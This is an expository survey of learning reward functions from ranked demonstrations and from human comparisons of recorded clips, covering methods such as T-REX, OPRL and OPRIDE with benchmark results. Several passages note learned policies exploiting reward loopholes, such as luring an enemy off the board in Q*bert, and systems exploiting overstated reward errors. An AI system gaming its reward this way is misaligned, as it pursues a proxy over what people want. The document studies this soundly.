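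Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots and eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. In Pong its learned reward function favoured long games in which neither side won by much, which is the dawdling problem. Its most striking score, 32,346 against 800 in Q\*bert, came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward function predicted true scores poorly in that game, so the score is weak evidence that T-REX had learned the game's objective.

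Human rankings were much noisier. When crowd workers compared videos of the same games, the majority answer was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. In a separate test, T-REX learned from novice human players' runs, again ranked by true score, and beat the best human run in three of five games.

Brown and colleagues also tried sorting a learning program's runs by date, which takes no extra work, on the assumption that later runs were better. For simulated robots, this usually worked about as well as sorting by true score. An old log of someone learning to steer a robot might be usable in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formally models a related case, in which the person is still learning what is good. The person makes noisily rational choices based on a current estimate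 of the reward, and the total error in those estimates grows more slowly than the number of steps. Early choices may therefore be misleading, but on average the estimates approach the truth.

### Making a ranking out of noise

In the same year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then runs the copy repeatedly, replacing more and more of its actions with random ones, and ranks the runs from least noisy (best) to most noisy (worst). T-REX learns a reward function from that ranking. Outcomes that disappear as the noise increases are probably what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and those that become more common are probably bad.

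D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. The gains were 77% for a hopping robot, 418% for a running one, and an average of 39% across the Atari games. Brown and colleagues excluded Q\*bert from that average, a game in which D-REX found a known loophole worth almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where D-REX averaged −9.5 and the demonstrations averaged 3.7. These figures are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrators were again partly trained programs.

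The paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward function is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The guarantee holds if

$$J(\pi^*)-J(D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. On the right, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. If the largest error is 0.1, the last term is 2 at $\gamma=0.9$ but 20 at $\gamma=0.99$, so small errors about what someone wants matter more when the system plans further ahead. The condition is also easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, because there is more room for improvement,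 though worse demonstrations may well make the reward harder to learn.

Two other results in the paper explain why rankings help. An inferred reward function can make the expert's behaviour optimal and still rate a terrible alternative as highly as a decent one, but a ranking that includes both alternatives rules this out. If each comparison cut the space of possible reward weights at random, seven comparisons would remove 99% of it, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw such random comparisons in practice.

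D-REX's evidence of intent depends on the assumption that the demonstrator did better than chance. It would fail on a log of random behaviour, because a copy of that behaviour is already random and adding noise changes nothing. D-REX also has to carry out its noisy runs, which is harmless in an Atari game but could injure someone if a robot holding a kettle replaced half its movements with random ones. T-REX needs no new runs to learn its reward function, but both methods then train the final policy by trial and error, for 50 million frames in each Atari game. Both infer intent from a log but leave open how to act on it without trials.

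*SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX and uses it as a benchmark for long adversarial tasks. It also identifies a weakness in comparing pieces of long demonstrations. A clip of the robot loading a tray and a clip of it washing a pan may be hard to compare, even if one comes from an evening when the robot did much better overall.

### Errors that come from false beliefs

Random noise is a poor description of many human errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies language models trained on people's comparisons of their answers. It argues that using the same fixed $\beta$ for every judgment treats systematic bias as uniform noise, and proposes changing $\beta$ so that judgments likely to be biased count for less. This limits the damage from a biased judgment but doesn't recover what the person would have said without the bias.

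A mistake can reveal what a person wants if the system accounts for why she made it. Suppose a tenant thinks the robot stops the moment she releases the joystick, when it rolls on for half a metre. Every day she lets go at the edge of the rug, and the robot ends up in the middle of it. A system that assumes she knows how the robot moves will conclude that she likes it on the rug, and more recordings will strengthen that conclusion. If the system accounts for her mistaken belief, the same recordings are evidence that she wants the robot to stop short of the rug.

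Reddy and colleagues built their 2018 method on this idea. They assume that a person's actions are close to the best ones in the world as the person imagines it. In their version of the noisily rational model, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\hat T$ gives the probabilities that the person expects for it, in place of the true probabilities $T$. The method has two stages. It first watches the person do tasks whose goals it already knows, and searches for the $\hat T$ that makes those actions most probable. It then keeps $\hat T$ fixed and uses it to work out what the person wants in a new task.

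The first stage needs several tasks with different goals. With only one task, the actions fit the absurd theory that the person expects every button to lead straight to the goal. Having many goals rules this out, because the same beliefs then have to explain very different choices. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person meant each button press as one of the actions actually available, which helped when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

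The simulated users in the test moved around a grid with badly wrong ideas about how it worked. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover their rewards, but it succeeded when it used the beliefs from the first stage. A rival method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this approach.

In the test with people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. From their unassisted play on nine known landing sites, the method inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then took each key press, worked out where the player expected it to lead, and fired whichever thruster would actually lead there. Players crashed significantly less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with the statement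 that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but nobody could check whether they matched what the players believed. The players' intent was also only the next position they wanted to reach, so the study didn't show that the method can recover a person's lasting preferences from a log of mistakes. Reddy and colleagues assumed that beliefs stay fixed. In tasks with continuous motion, they modelled those beliefs with at most seven parameters, and a tenant's beliefs about her kitchen would need many more.

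The first stage needs known goals because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their irrationality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on learning how people err, but does not require the type of error to be specified. It uses supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) to map behaviour directly to rewards, however suboptimal the behaviour is. The motivation is a theoretical result that a wrong model of how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that if a demonstrator is mistaken about the objective, the bias remains however many demonstrations the system collects.

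### Several demonstrators of unknown skill

A log often comes from several people, and their skill levels may not be recorded. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for a set of feasible reward functions without assuming that any demonstrator was optimal. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use the differences between demonstrators to separate good actions from bad ones. They assume that everyone mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. If one tenant steers well 80% of the time and another only 20%, an action that appears mostly in the first tenant's recordings is probably a good one. Their method trains a classifier to predict who produced each recorded action, uses it to estimate how good the action is, and uses those estimates to estimate each person's skill. It then repeats the process with the new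 skill levels.

The method was tested on data from six simulated demonstrators, which mixed actions from a fully trained policy and a half-trained one. When the demonstrators' share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method labelled at least 99.9% of the recorded actions correctly. When all six were bad, with only 5% to 15% good actions, between 43% and 79% of the actions it labelled good were good. A second stage of practice in the simulator raised this to between 88% and 99.9%. On a walking task with four-legged robots, the final policy scored 5,932, while the best rival that also learned from the unsorted data scored 1,473. In the three other tasks with bad demonstrators, it beat the same rivals but did worse than a system trained only on the good actions. All these policies needed practice in the simulator, so the results don't show how well the method would work with the recorded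 data alone.

The system can also get the labels backwards. The recordings fit equally well if the first tenant steers well 20% of the time and the second 80%, with every good action relabelled as bad. Without an answer from someone who knows which behaviour is good, the system could mistake the least skilled tenant for the most skilled. Pan and colleagues therefore show an expert a few recorded actions and ask whether the labels are right. They used five such questions in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

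## Inferring a reward from a person's comparisons of recorded clips

When a log is random, all the evidence of intent has to come from a person. In OPRL, the method of Shin and Brown and later of Shin and colleagues, a person watches clips from the log and says which she prefers. The new tenant, for example, could spend an evening comparing short recordings of the robot in her kitchen.

### How OPRL works

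1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short clips and pair them up.
2. Show the person one pair and record which clip she prefers.
3. Fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each state, so that preferred clips get higher totals.
4. Choose another pair, usually one on which the current model is unsure, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of questions runs out.
5. Run the fitted model over the whole log and write a reward beside every step, including those the person never saw.
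6. Give the scored log to an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which produces the policy.

In a simple maze, Shin and colleagues began with five random pairs and added one per round. Fifteen answers were enough to produce scores for a million recorded steps because the network scores a state from its features, such as position and velocity. An answer about one clip therefore also changes the scores of similar states elsewhere in the log. A simulated running robot, whose state takes 17 numbers to describe instead of the maze's four, needed more answers. They began with 50 pairs for that task and added ten per round.

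Because the clips are recordings, asking the tenant to compare them requires neither a simulator nor a new trial. She can judge a clip of the robot dropping a mug without the robot having to drop another. Step 6 needs no new trials either, because the recorded next states are the evidence of what each action leads to. However, the tenant can judge only what the robot has already done, so if it never carried a tray past a sleeping cat, she has no clip of that to judge.

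### From answers to rewards

Step 3 needs a rule that connects the scores to the answers. OPRL uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward that the network gives to the states in clip $\sigma$, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\exp R(\sigma_1)}{\exp R(\sigma_1)+\exp R(\sigma_2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2)]\right)}$$

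This is the noisily rational model with clips in place of actions and $\beta=1$. If the clips have total rewards of 3 and 2, the person has a $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, chance of preferring the first. The chance is 50% if the totals are equal and 95% if the first is higher by 3. It depends only on the difference, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%.

Training then looks for the rewards that make the person's actual answers most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss

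$$L=-\sum_i\left[y_i\log P(\sigma_1^i\succ\sigma_2^i)+(1-y_i)\log P(\sigma_2^i\succ\sigma_1^i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if she preferred the first clip in pair $i$ and 0 if she preferred the second. Some versions allow ties and set $y_i$ to 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if she prefers the first clip and 1.31 if she prefers the second, so a surprising answer counts for more. *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses the same model and a cross-entropy loss.

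Suppose each state has its own adjustable score, no state appears twice, and the first clip's total score starts 1 above the second's. After she answers, one training step raises the score of every state in the chosen clip by $\eta(1-P)$ and lowers the score of every state in the rejected clip by the same amount, where $P$ is the probability the model gave her answer and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and five states per clip, choosing the first clip moves each score by 0.027. The first clip's lead grows to 1.27, and the predicted chance that she would choose it again rises from 73% to 78%. If she chooses the second clip instead, each score moves by 0.073, and the first clip's predicted chance falls from 73% to 57%.

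If both clips begin with the same trip from the charging dock, the changes to the estimated rewards of those shared states cancel out. But one answer can't show which of the remaining states the person cared about. If she prefers a clip in which the robot crosses the rug and puts a mug on the left-hand shelf, the estimated reward for crossing the rug rises as much as the one for reaching the shelf. Separating the two requires other pairs, such as one with a clip in which the robot reaches the shelf without crossing the rug.

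Luck causes a version of this problem that is harder to fix. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gamble that has a good result 10% of the time and a harmful one otherwise, with a safe alternative that has a neutral result. In a small dataset of four comparisons, a lucky gamble beats the safe choice twice, a lucky gamble beats an unlucky one once, and the safe choice beats an unlucky gamble once. All four answers are correct, but the gamble beats the safe choice more often than it loses to it, so the model scores gambling above playing safe. Gao and colleagues make the reward for a step depend on what happened next in the clip. They then average that reward over likely futures, estimated from the full log, which brings the 90% chance of a bad result back into the score.

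### Stitching

The simulated robot learned to circle a maze anticlockwise from recordings of random trips. It could do so by *stitching*, or joining parts of different recordings into a longer behaviour.

Suppose the fitted reward is 1 for each side of the maze that the robot covers anticlockwise. Each recorded trip covers two sides at most, so if the discount factor is 0.9 per side, the best recorded trip returns $1+0.9=1.9$. But many offline learners break the log into single steps and set the value of each step to its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If one trip comes down the left side and another passes through the same corner at a similar velocity on its way along the bottom, the value of the second trip's remaining steps also counts towards the first. Repeating the calculation carries value all the way round the maze, until endless circling is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$.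 The resulting policy switches from one trip's actions to another's wherever the trips overlap.

Shin and colleagues mostly used a slightly different algorithm, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to better returns than usual. But it also weighs each step separately, so it can switch from one recorded trip to another partway through.

Stitching depends on recorded trips that overlap. If no trip turned from the left side into the bottom, better answers from the person would not complete the circle. The reward must also score movement along the way, because an orbit has no destination. Comparing clips may be less suitable when only the destination matters, which Shin and colleagues suggest is why 15 answers weren't enough in a larger maze with a fixed goal.

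### What other kinds of feedback demand

A demonstration demands the most from the tenant, because she has to steer the robot well herself. If she scores clips instead, she has to give each one a number and use the scale consistently from day to day. If she compares two clips, she only has to say which is better. The drawback is that she gives the same answer whether the robot in the worse clip was slightly clumsy or started a fire.

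She could also say how much better one clip was, but finer answers take more work. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, infer the strength of preferences using only "better", "worse" and "equal". Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list. Suppose the list already has seven clips. The person compares a new clip with the fourth, then with the second or sixth depending on her answer, and then with a clip next to that one. These three answers fix the new clip's place and produce seven ranked pairs, one with each clip in the list. If she finds two clips equal, they share a place. When a clip ranks between two others, the reward model has to put its total reward between theirs, so it learns a larger difference between the outer two than between either of them and the middle clip.

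In the tests, LiRE got about 11 ranked pairs from each answer and used about one new clip for every two answers, compared with four if each question had used a separate pair. Choi and colleagues also changed the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing $\exp R$ with $R$ itself and keeping it positive. For clips with total rewards of 3 and 2, this lowers the predicted chance of preferring the first from 73% to 60%. The change spreads out the fitted rewards of the better clips and accounts for much of the improvement on some tasks. The table shows how often a simulated robot arm succeeded after 500 simulated answers.

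| Method | Close a box | Turn a dial | Pull a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, $\exp R$ | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Ranked lists, $\exp R$ | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Separate pairs, $R$ | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Ranked lists, $R$ | 52% | 79% | 96% |

With the same number of answers, LiRE succeeded in 67% of attempts at pressing a button from above and OPRL in 12%, but OPRL did better at sweeping, succeeding in 94% of attempts against LiRE's 78%. In the only test with human answers, one of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method. LiRE then succeeded at the button task 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the same formula applied to separate pairs. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one person, who knew what the study was about.

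Each question used to build a ranked list depends on the previous answer, so several people cannot work on the same list at once. The person's preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A single wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and create several false pairs. Even so, when Choi and colleagues made as many as 30% of the answers wrong, the success rate fell less with LiRE than it did with separate pairs.

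### Learning without a reward model

Errors in the reward model carry over into the policy. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared fitted rewards with true ones in two simulated walking tasks and found that the fitted rewards bunched in the middle of the range. A separate reward model is also another network to tune. Several methods therefore skip the reward model.

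Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the reward of an action can be calculated from the values:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

In the maze, for example, every side of the endless circle is worth 10, so the implied reward is $10-0.9\times10=1$. The method, IPL, puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the value function $Q$ directly on the person's answers, while also improving the policy. It needs a penalty on large implied rewards because adding a constant to every reward raises all the values without changing the predicted answers, so the values could otherwise grow without limit. Without the penalty, the score on one hopping task fell from 74 to 10.

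On six of the eight tasks with human answers, IPL came within 5% of a carefully tuned reward model or beat it. Its results also varied less between training runs, and it used 20% fewer parameters. However, the implied reward keeps changing as the policy improves, which sometimes made training less stable.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and train only a policy. They assume that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Suppose the robot earns a reward only for reaching the sink. Two clips that end before it gets there have the same total, even if it was heading for the sink in one and away from it in the other. Regret distinguishes them. In the version of reinforcement learning that Hejna and colleagues use, an action's regret can be read off from how probable the best policy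 makes it, so the formula for preferences becomes

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. For one-step clips from the same state, with $\alpha$ and the discount factor both 1, a policy that gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2 predicts that the person will prefer the first 75% of the time. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit her answers.

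CPL ran 1.6 times faster than a comparable two-stage method when learning from images, with less than a quarter of the parameters. But in its main tests, simulated annotators chose by regret, as CPL assumes. With human answers, CPL scored 109 to the two-stage method's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 to its 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single annotator for the walking data followed rules that regret describes badly. A small number of answers can also fit many policies, including some that favour actions missing from the recorded data, so CPL needs an extra term that favours recorded actions.

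*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy from preferences without first inferring a reward. The method, DPPO, measures the average distance between the actions in a clip and the actions the policy would take in the same states, then trains the policy to be closer to preferred clips than to rejected ones. To use the rest of the log, DPPO first trains a second network to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, so it still models preferences but never has to divide them into rewards for single steps. On tasks where a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, DPPO averaged 76, the better of two reward-model methods averaged 48, and methods given the true rewards averaged at most 53. An and colleagues think value-based methods struggle because the hand has 24 joints to control.

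The reward model does better in other tests. Choi and colleagues found that, with 500 simulated answers, a basic reward model opened a drawer in 98% of attempts, compared with 36% for DPPO and 19% for IPL. They built their datasets because policies can do well on some popular benchmarks even with the wrong reward, so the failures of DPPO and IPL deserve some weight. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises preference methods that need paired trajectories for being unable to evaluate actions outside the data.

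Without a reward model, the tenant's preferences are also harder to reuse on a different robot. If she buys one with a longer arm, a learned reward for mugs on the left-hand shelf still applies, and an engineer can train a new policy on a new log without asking her anything. A policy trained by CPL or DPPO combines her preferences with the old arm's movements. It is also harder to check, because it has no explicit score for the rug that someone could look up.

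### Inconsistent annotators

Random mistakes weaken the evidence but don't reverse the order of the clips as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong. Suppose the tenant would prefer the first clip 73% of the time but presses the wrong key in 20% of cases. The tenant then chooses the first clip 64% of the time, and its fitted lead shrinks from 1 to 0.57. With 40% wrong, the lead shrinks to 0.18, which is hard to detect with a hundred answers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests methods against such mistakes by flipping 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers in human datasets of 100 to 500 pairs.

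People also depart from the official reward in consistent ways. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it to help them when the choice was close. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A test that treats the official reward as the truth would count these answers as errors, though they may be the best evidence of what the volunteers wanted.

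The design of the question can also add noise. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not among its authors each compared 50 pairs of clips per task. They could not call a tie, so anyone who was indifferent had to pick at random. The method still did significantly better than competing methods at opening a door, so it can evidently handle some of this noise.

Much of the human data in this field comes from people who had instructions. The PAWS annotators received a description of the task, and An and colleagues told their annotators which behaviours were desirable. Their comparisons mainly test whether a method works when people apply a given standard imperfectly, whereas a tenant judging her own kitchen judges it only by what she wants.

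Pooling answers from people with different preferences creates another difficulty. If half a household wants the mugs on the left shelf and half wants them on the right, the Bradley–Terry model gives both shelves the same score. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced answers may mix preferences in this way, which is hard for methods designed for a single annotator. Giving each person a separate $\beta$ would help with differences in reliability. It would be high for a careful annotator, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently presses the wrong key. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also addresses learning from several experts. But giving a negative $\beta$ to someone who prefers the other shelf would wrongly treat their preference as an error.

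Asking a person the same question twice can help distinguish disagreement from carelessness. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people to choose suitable actions for a robot in various scenes, treats differences between participants as real disagreement and estimates noise from how consistently each participant answers repeated questions. But if a tenant answers only 15 questions and five of them are repeats, there are only ten different comparisons to learn her preferences from.

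## Choosing which clips to show, recorded or imagined

A log cut into 1,000 clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, and the tenant may lose patience after comparing 15. Most of the pairs would waste her time. If the robot already has good evidence that she hates broken mugs, another clip of a mug breaking will teach it very little. OPRL therefore tries to ask about pairs on which its reward model is unsure, so it needs a way to measure that uncertainty.

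### Measuring what an answer would teach

A single network can't provide this measure well. It may predict a 50% chance that she prefers the first clip because she is indifferent, or because it has never trained on anything like these clips. The usual solution is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same answers from different random starting weights. The models all fit her answers, so they tend to agree about similar clips, but their predictions often differ on unfamiliar clips, where her answers don't force them to agree. OPRL uses an ensemble of seven models.

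The simplest rule is to count the models' votes. If a fraction $p$ of the models predict that she will prefer the first clip, the *disagreement* score is $p(1-p)$. With five models, a 3–2 split scores $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, a 4–1 split scores 0.16, and a unanimous vote scores 0.

Votes ignore how confident each model is. Two models that predict 51% and 49% are split just as evenly as two that predict 95% and 5%, although they hardly disagree at all. *Information gain* corrects for this by measuring how much her answer should reduce the uncertainty about which reward model is right. For $M$ models that predict probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ with average $\bar p$, it is

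$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. In natural units (nats), it is 0.69 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is how unpredictable her answer is to someone who doesn't know which model is right, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if they did know.

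| Predictions of two models | $H(\bar p)$ | Average of $H(p_i)$ | Information gain | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both models predict that she is indifferent. Her answer is unpredictable, but it would not favour either model, so the question is not worth asking.

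Shin and colleagues tried both rules. For each new question, their system draws random pairs from the log, scores them, and shows the person the pair with the highest score. They also tried replacing the ensemble with dropout, which takes less compute. Dropout runs one network 30 times with random parts of its last layer switched off, and treats the 30 results as if they came from separate models.

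### How well the rules worked in OPRL

In the main comparison, software answered the questions and always preferred the clip with the higher true return. The table gives averages over three training runs. A score of 100 equals the performance of the policy that the same offline algorithm learned from the true rewards, and 0 equals that of random behaviour.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
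|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues write in their closing discussion that it won on all five, but their traffic result contradicts this. Dropout did worse than the ensembles and beat random questions only on the small maze with the disagreement rule.

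Three runs are too few for a firm comparison. When Shin and colleagues recalculated the medium maze results with an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, random questions scored 90.6 and disagreement 91.4, so most of the original 15-point gap seems to come from an unusually bad run with random questions. The result also depends on the algorithm that learns the policy. With another offline algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning, disagreement scored lower than random questions on both mazes (54.8 against 87.0 and 33.1 against 41.1), while information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4.

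Disagreement had no advantage with real people either. Six participants each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze in advance, because the ensemble took too long to retrain between questions. Each query rule then picked 15 of those answers. The average raw score was 119.8 for random questions and 117.3 for disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Shin and colleagues think 100 pairs were too few for the rule to choose from, which is plausible because the two rules tied when all 600 answers were pooled. But the study gives no evidence that choosing questions by disagreement helps real users.

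The traffic task also shows that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. After ten rounds of questions, the reward models trained on disagreement queries predicted 88% of unseen comparisons correctly, against 84% for random queries, but the policy they produced was worse.

### Asking about the best policy

A robot that picks its questions by how uncertain it is about rewards can end up asking about behaviour that no sensible policy would choose. Suppose it doesn't know whether the tenant would rather it dropped a mug on the tiles or on the rug. Its reward models may disagree strongly about this, so under a disagreement rule it will ask her. But her answer won't change what it does, because it can carry the mug safely to the shelf, which is better than either.

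Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, give an abstract version of this example and propose to ask about the best policy instead of the whole reward function. After each answer, their method retrains the reward models and uses offline reinforcement learning to calculate a value function $V_i$ from each one. It then looks for the two clips that maximise

$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\right)-\left(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

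Suppose model 1 assigns clip A a value of 10 and clip B a value of 4, while model 2 assigns them 5 and 9. The score is $|(10-5)-(4-9)|=10$. A leads by 6 under model 1 and B leads by 4 under model 2, so her answer will count heavily against one of the models. If model 1 had valued both clips 5 points higher than model 2, the score would be 0, since the models would predict the same answer.

Using values instead of rewards leads to fewer questions about dropped mugs. Values are calculated as if the robot will act well from then on, which under both models means carrying the mug safely, so the models' disagreement about where a mug should land hardly changes the values.

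The method also changes how the robot uses the finished reward model. Ten answers leave many errors in the rewards, and an algorithm that maximises return will tend to exploit errors that overstate the reward. Yang and colleagues therefore lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each training batch where the ensemble's value estimates vary most. One such step cuts the value of everything after it by 30% instead of 1%. After ten in a row, a future value of 100 counts for about 3 instead of 90, so the robot effectively stops planning for rewards that come after a long run of uncertain steps. This makes the robot cautious only if future value is positive, as it is under their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If future value were negative, discounting it more heavily would make the uncertain path look better.

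### What OPRIDE's results show

Yang and colleagues gave each method ten answers per task and averaged the results over five training runs. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, they report an average score of 65.3 for OPRIDE and 30.4 for OPRL, although OPRIDE's ten listed scores average 67.3. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through mazes, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL averaged 27.1.

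The query rule doesn't account for all of this improvement. OPRIDE uses the same type of network as an earlier method, Preference Transformer, which scored 50.4 on AntMaze without OPRIDE's query or discount rules. Most of the gap between OPRIDE and OPRL on AntMaze therefore doesn't depend on either rule. The rules matter much more on Meta-World, where Preference Transformer scored only 31.4. LiRE, the ranked-list method, came closest to OPRIDE on Meta-World, averaging 60.5 on the same ten tasks. Information Directed Reward Learning, another method that selects informative questions, scored 57.0 on Meta-World and 52.8 on AntMaze.

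An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, distinguishes the two rules more clearly. It covers seven Meta-World tasks, and the two where the query rule made the most difference are shown below.

| Query rule | Discount rule | Average of seven tasks | Sweep | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Preference Transformer) | No | 45.8 | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| Random | Yes | 58.1 | 28.7 | 13.8 |
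| Disagreement | Yes | 56.8 | 18.2 | 9.7 |
| Value differences | Yes | 83.5 | 78.5 | 79.0 |

With the discount rule in place, choosing questions by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and choosing them by value differences did much better than either. Two tasks, sweeping and inserting a peg, account for about two thirds of the improvement over random questions. The gain on the other five tasks averaged about 13 points, which is still substantial for ten answers.

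The evidence for the discount rule is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that lowering the discount factor beats penalising uncertain rewards on all seven tasks, sometimes by more than 60 points. But the scores for penalised rewards are identical to those they list elsewhere for a method that also chose its questions at random, so the comparison changed how questions were chosen too. When both methods choose questions at random, lowering the discount factor still scores higher on average, 58.1 to 46.6.

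The rule also needs tuning. On a task where the arm picks an object from a bin, the score was 93 when the rule applied to 30% of steps, but 71 at 10% and 73 at 50%. Raising the lower discount factor from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the score to 75. Researchers with a simulator can try several settings and keep the best, but an operator who has only a log can't, and might not get the published results.

More answers helped up to a point. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with 10 answers to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, but only to 80 with 100. In a test with real people, 15 experienced gamers each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and OPRIDE scored highest in every game. In Breakout it scored 257, against 154 for Information Directed Reward Learning and 126 for OPRL. This is better evidence than the OPRL user study that the choice of questions can matter when people give the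 answers.

A tenant might find the process slow, however, because the robot has to retrain its value functions after each answer. Training for a ten-question task took about an hour on one graphics card.

### Inventing the missing clip

A query rule can only choose clips that are in the log. If every recorded trip to the sink crosses the rug, the robot could make a new trip that avoids the rug, but that would mean exploring live again. Or it could use the log to learn a model of how the flat works, and use the model to generate a clip.

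Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed this idea into a method called ReQueST. It first trains a model on recorded behaviour, which in their tests came from random actions. The model predicts which starting states are likely and what each action leads to. ReQueST then searches for an imaginary trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

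$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ scores how useful the clip would be, $p$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. There are four versions of $J$, and each round of questions uses one clip from each:

- **Most uncertain.** The ensemble disagrees about the clip, so the person's judgment should change the reward model.
- **Highest predicted reward.** If the person dislikes what the reward model rates best, she has exposed an error that the robot would otherwise exploit.
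- **Lowest predicted reward.** These clips show accidents, which are rare in most logs.
- **Most novel.** The clip differs from everything she has judged so far, which helps early on, when the ensemble's uncertainty is unreliable.

In ReQueST, a person labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe. Reddy and colleagues say that having the person compare two clips would also work in principle.

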